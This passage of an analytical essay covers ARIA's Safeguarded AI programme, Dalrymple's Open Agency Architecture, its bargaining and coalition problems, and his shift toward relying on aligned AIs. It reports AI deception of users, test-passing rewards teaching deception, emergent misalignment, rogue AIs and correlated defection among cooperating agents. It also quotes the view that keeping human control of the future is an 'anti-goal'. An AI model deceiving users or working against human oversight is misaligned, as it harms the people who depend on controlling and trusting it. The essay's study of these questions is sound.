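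ARIA cancelled that award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he had expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him because he expected general models to supply many of the necessary abilities "by default". He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

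This was a sensible use of public money. An organisation with £18 million was unlikely to stay ahead of companies that spend billions, and a specialised model might have been out of date before it was finished. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend.

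In 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though the first-phase projects could finish as scheduled. ARIA had wanted to show a way of deploying AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA, the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make risky dual-use AI (AI with both civilian and harmful uses) openly available. If developers had withheld their most powerful models, a gatekeeper might have been the only way for a grid operator to use one. Once anyone could buy access to a capable model, the gatekeeper had to compete with that model directly.

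The two cancellations removed the experiments that would have provided the most evidence about the safety tax. Nobody knows whether a certified controller for a power grid would have outperformed an uncertified one, or whether an operator would have bought it.

In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave a second reason for the new direction: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. As she describes it for ARIA, the programme now aims to let fleets of AI agents produce software, hardware designs and scientific models that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, and she hopes that other people will build its most important applications afterwards.

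The same month, ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack what they built. Work runs in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team spends a week trying to break the results, and in the last week everyone reviews the findings and picks a harder target. The first projects were to start in September 2026, and all were to end by November 2027.

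By October ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In December it was still accepting proposals from more blue teams. Meanwhile, some of the theoretical work has ended. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning theory and several others as closed.

### Faster AI also makes proofs cheaper

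The AI progress that overtook the OAA has also made its tools easier to build. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That rate, fewer than 350 lines per person per year, is too slow to secure a country's infrastructure. But in a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 formal specifications, off-the-shelf language models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Programmers have also used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and to prove that decompressing a file always gives back the original data.

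Faster AI also makes these proofs more urgent. Ammann describes models that find security flaws experts had missed for decades, including one that was 27 years old. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but they have to install each repair on working systems, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. ARIA puts the worldwide value of solving this part of cybersecurity at £1 trillion a year or more. That figure is for a complete solution, which eight projects won't deliver, but even a small fraction of that value would repay the programme many times over.

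AI companies may also make the tools more useful by pursuing their own interests. Dalrymple expects them to want hard tasks for training their models, and a proof checker provides a good training signal because passing a few tests isn't enough to satisfy it. If the companies train on ARIA's open-source tools, their next models will be better at using them.

The present programme is much better placed to compete with AI agents than the OAA was. The OAA plan was for the world to hold back ordinary agents until something safer was ready. The new tools use those agents, and a bank or a phone maker can adopt one verified component without waiting for anyone else to agree. Proofs have become easier to produce, but Ammann warns that writing the right specification for a real system, and doing so at scale, "remains genuinely hard".

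## Is a coordinated pivotal process realistic or desirable?

The OAA works only if many governments and companies agree to use it. Its supporters see this as one of its main attractions, but Dalrymple himself eventually gave up the assumption.

A laboratory that used its AI to shut down every rival would be deciding for the whole world. In the OAA, by contrast, the parties would write the specifications together, bargain over the policies that pass the checks, and vote before anything runs. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, Dalrymple argued that leaders would find it easier to join such a coalition than to keep racing if they knew how the coalition would govern the result and expected to do better than under the status quo. They would also have to believe that the race could end in catastrophe even for the winner. Dalrymple was more optimistic than some that this belief was already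 widespread.

He also expected different AI companies to be good at different parts of the work. That would suit a project with many contributing partners, like the International Space Station, better than one like the Manhattan Project.

The plan is also meant to prevent misuse. An AI that obeys its owner is still dangerous if the owner wants a biological weapon. Under the OAA, no single owner gives the orders, and a policy for attacking one of the parties would have to satisfy that party's own specifications. Kolly and Segerie thought this would attract more stakeholders, since few other plans deal with both accidents and misuse.

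Segerie reviewed the plan about two years later and thought it was the only one that could produce an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period. Segerie thought its added value was that it could do so in a somewhat ethical and democratic way, but also found international coordination "an even bigger bottleneck" than expected, for this plan and all the others.

### Who gets a vote, and how much does it count?

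Kolly and Segerie asked who the stakeholders would be. Stakeholders might be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies or generations, including future ones. Someone would have to decide who speaks for each of them, how much weight each gets, and how to compare one group's losses with another's.

An invented example shows how much depends on the answers. Two parties, North and South, are choosing between two policies that have passed every safety check. Each party has scored how much it would gain from each policy compared with having no deal.

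| Policy | North's gain | South's gain |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 5 |

Neither policy is better for both parties, so both are Pareto-optimal and the proofs can't determine which to choose. Dalrymple left the exact bargaining rule open. Nash bargaining, a standard rule, multiplies the two parties' gains and picks the policy with the larger product. With equal weights, it picks Y, by 20 to 18. If North's weight is twice South's, the rule squares North's gain before multiplying and picks X, by 162 to 80. The choice switches from Y to X once North has about 53% of the total weight.

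Dalrymple's solver could also use a public source of random numbers to choose between policies. If X has probability p, North expects 4 + 5p and South expects 5 − 3p. The product of these expected values is largest when p is about 43% with equal weights, and about 84% when North's weight is double South's.

The result also depends on how well each country would do without a deal. Suppose North has the stronger AI industry and would do 3 points better without a deal than the table assumes. Its gains from a deal shrink to 6 and 1, and X now wins by 12 to 5 even with equal weights. A country could therefore improve its position by racing ahead before the talks begin, which the coalition is supposed to discourage.

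If the parties added their gains instead of multiplying them, X would win the original contest by 11 to 9. But adding assumes that a point for North is worth the same as a point for South, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a religion and a company. The final vote offers little protection, because a party with two-thirds of the votes can approve a policy alone.

Dalrymple acknowledged this gap, writing that it isn't enough to impose the OAA and that its backers must also say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power. He gave citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples, but didn't choose between them. ARIA later invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to work on making the technology governable through representative, collective decisions. Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA still lists combining people's preferences fairly as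 an open challenge.

A commenter under Dalrymple's post thought the idea was far too ambitious, writing, "We have never steered any world." The commenter suggested starting with much simpler simulated worlds and using them to test new systems of government, such as futarchy, which uses prediction markets to choose policies. Dalrymple agreed. Such experiments would need few resources and could reveal bad bargaining rules before anyone relied on them.

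### Would the stopgap ever end?

Dalrymple meant the OAA as a stopgap. He said he would prefer AIs that people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but he feared that AGI would arrive before them unless someone also built a defensive system that needed less moral insight. He thought that relying on the OAA forever would waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential.

Yet the top-level policy might run for decades, and Kolly and Segerie warned that a partial list of rules could be risky over that time. Dalrymple replied that the founding coalition would set the time limit by weighing the harm of lock-in against the time needed to solve alignment properly. This is reasonable in principle, but the coalition would have to guess when a research breakthrough would come.

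The sceptical reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post understood the OAA to be a stable end state, because it offers no way to safely automate safety research. Dalrymple didn't intend it to be one, but it could easily become one. If the time limit ran out before anyone had solved alignment, the coalition would have to renew the policy or release AI that nobody knew how to control, and it would probably renew. After a few renewals, many people would be living under bargaining weights that others had agreed before they were born. Deleting the policy also wouldn't undo all its effects, because Dalrymple expected it to build planetary-scale infrastructure.

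### Would a coalition frighten its rivals?

Critch's argument against pivotal acts is mostly about the harm that intending one does years before anyone acts. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he predicts that a laboratory planning to disable its competitors will have to hire people who can tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. Those people will distrust outsiders and eventually each other. If they ever get the technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. Critch does think humanity should have a way to destroy hardware that is running out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it.

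An open coalition avoids much of this, since a rival that feels threatened can join. But the OAA needs only a weighted majority of the people whose decisions matter. To a country in the minority, other countries preparing together to change the world without its consent would look a lot like a pivotal act. Critch's objection therefore weakens as the coalition grows, and a coalition that left out one major AI power might make the race worse.

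Even a broad coalition might need force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* by asking what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers, and who would control the weapons used against them. He had talked about burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI, to be frank about how frightening any such plan is. He thought Critch's worldwide defence system sounded gentler only because Critch had left it vague.

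The OAA has the same problem. Dalrymple described in detail how the parties would reach a decision, but he didn't say what the pivotal process would be or what it could do to people who refused to take part. One of Kolly and Segerie's examples is a very persuasive chatbot, which might involve no violence but would do little to reassure people worried about consent.

A commenter under Critch's first post suggested treating technical and political ability as substitutes, so that a group with less of one needs more of the other. By that standard the OAA is extremely demanding, because it needs both one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history and an agreement among groups competing over the same technology.

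### Could it grow from the bottom up?

The Gaia Network proposal of December 2023 shares most of Dalrymple's goals but argues that one massive project is the wrong way to reach them. It doubts that a collaboration like CERN could grow a thousandfold. It also asks what legal status the OAA's many narrow policies would have, and whether the plan implies a planned economy.

One alternative is for companies, scientists and regulators each to publish a model of what they know best, such as a farm or a supply chain. The models would exchange predictions, and several models of the same thing could compete, so nobody would have to agree on a single description of the world. People would join because it helped their business. An early prototype used data from farming and conservation projects in Colombia.

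This removes the need for a treaty at the start, and it quickly tests each model against reality. But one of the designers admitted that joining has little or no advantage while the network has few models. A reader who had tried to follow all the linked material couldn't come up with a single example of how the network might solve somebody's problem.

The network also lacks the OAA's strict proofs, at least at first, and developers could still build dangerous AI outside it. Its designers argue that if much of the economy ran through a transparent network, a rogue AI would find it harder to gather resources unnoticed. That would be useful protection but wouldn't end the acute risk period.

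### Why Dalrymple gave up on coordination

In July 2026 Dalrymple, by then a technical adviser to ARIA's programme, told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he did from 2022 until 2025 had rested on the premise that he and others would develop a safe way to use AI, and that international coordination would then ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used it or an equivalent. He still thinks this is technically possible, but no longer thinks it is politically possible.

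One reason is China's effort to make its own advanced chips. The best chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Dalrymple cites a Reuters report from late 2025 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to end this dependence. He thinks the project ruins the case for slowing down together whether or not it succeeds, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will. He doesn't explain why that belief matters, but presumably a country that expects to catch up has less reason to accept limits now, and other countries can't count on restricting its chip supply to enforce them.

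The other reason is that, since about 2024, people have come to see AI as less dangerous. Another invented example shows why this matters so much. Two equally matched rivals are racing for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and with probability p the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Each can expect

50 × (1 − p)

from racing. If both use a safer and slower method instead, each gets 40 for certain. At p = 50% racing is worth only 25, so both prefer the agreement. At p = 5% it is worth 47.5, and both would rather race even if they could be sure that the other would keep its word. The switch comes at 20%.

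Dalrymple describes much the same situation. He said coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that some companies and governments would now be happier racing than if everyone magically slowed down. He himself puts the risk below 5%. Given the example's figures, someone who shares his estimate would have little reason to sign.

Davidad hasn't ruled out every agreement. He thinks a big warning shot that was "genuinely different from misuse" could change people's minds, though he considers this unlikely. He also thinks the United States and China could agree to offer their most capable models only to vetted organisations, because such a deal would still let both countries race militarily and economically. According to the programme's notes, it would also keep the most advanced capabilities behind filters and out of open-weight models,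 which anyone can download and run. This would preserve some of the OAA's protection against misuse but do little about accidents.

ARIA moved in the same direction. An earlier ARIA thesis had a section on international cooperation, with ideas such as joint working groups and shared funding. Ammann, who also doubts that agreement will come in time, has since turned the programme towards making society more resilient.

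### Aligned AIs in place of a treaty

Dalrymple now expects some rogue AIs and many more good ones. He wants ARIA's tools to help the good ones prove things to each other, so that they can build reliable systems together and defend against the rogues. He thinks the good AIs will cooperate easily because "Every good AI is good in the same way", whereas each rogue AI has a different goal.

He gave the example of 20 AIs working together, each with a one in 1,000 chance of defecting on any given day, and said a majority would never vote to defect. He is right if the failures are independent, because the chance that at least 11 defect on the same day is then about 2 in 10²⁸. But if all 20 share a flaw that makes them defect together, like the grid batteries with a common software fault, the chance is one in 1,000 every day, or about 31% over a year.

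Dalrymple thinks that giving the AIs different system prompts (standing instructions) would probably provide enough diversity, and that using different underlying models would be better still. But he also believes that a training technique has taught Anthropic's Claude models that rules don't count in simulations. A habit like that could affect every copy of a model, so different prompts may not be enough.

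The plan also requires most capable AIs to be good. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a written conversation from January 2026, Davidad and Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, discuss why Davidad believes they will be. He said AI is probably "in the right basin", meaning that further self-improvement will tend to make it better. He didn't think the models of 2026 could flawlessly oversee a pivotal process, but he expected AI development, if it continued on its current course, to produce systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way. He put the remaining risk at 5 to 8%.

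Part of Dalrymple's evidence comes from experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, and that training a model in one virtue therefore strengthens the others. The experiments suggest that bad traits spread together, but they don't show that good traits would survive repeated self-improvement. Dalrymple himself thinks that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to deceive.

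The rest of his evidence comes from long conversations with the models. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he claimed that the best models had grasped a "natural abstraction" of goodness, a concept that different minds would arrive at independently. Alfour replied that neither humans nor AIs have found such a concept. He said the models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt and regularly lie to him. He also warned that people who spend a lot of time with a chatbot gradually adapt their thinking to it without noticing that it isn't a reliable source of truth.

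Dalrymple conceded that models still often try to deceive their users. He compared them to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. He said that existing benchmarks don't measure this kind of goodness well, but that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov called Dalrymple's change of mind "quite strange and under-discussed", given how well he understood the risks.

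Dalrymple may be right about the models, but his evidence is much weaker than what he demanded in 2022, which was a proof that a stranger could check. In 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that his evidence was too personal to pass on.

### Who is still seeking an agreement?

Some governments are still pursuing coordination. In September 2026 the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he urged countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*,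 2026).

Stronger measures also have public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

The 2022 OAA would have fitted Burnham's principle well, because people had to approve each plan before an AI could carry it out. But Dalrymple's present view doesn't fit it. He told Vals that keeping recognisably human systems in control of the long-term future is an "anti-goal", something to avoid.

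The perception of risk could also rise again. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a recent cyberattack on the country's work and pensions ministry. But Dalrymple thinks it would take something other than misuse of this kind to revive an agreement to slow down.

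The Manchester Compact requires much less than the OAA did. Its three main elements don't require a shared world model or a bargain over goals, and a country could sign it and keep racing to develop AI. Its success therefore wouldn't show that Dalrymple was wrong about the larger agreement. The compact's independent checks could still create a use for ARIA's tools, because an inspector can check a proof about a piece of software without trusting the company or country that wrote the software.
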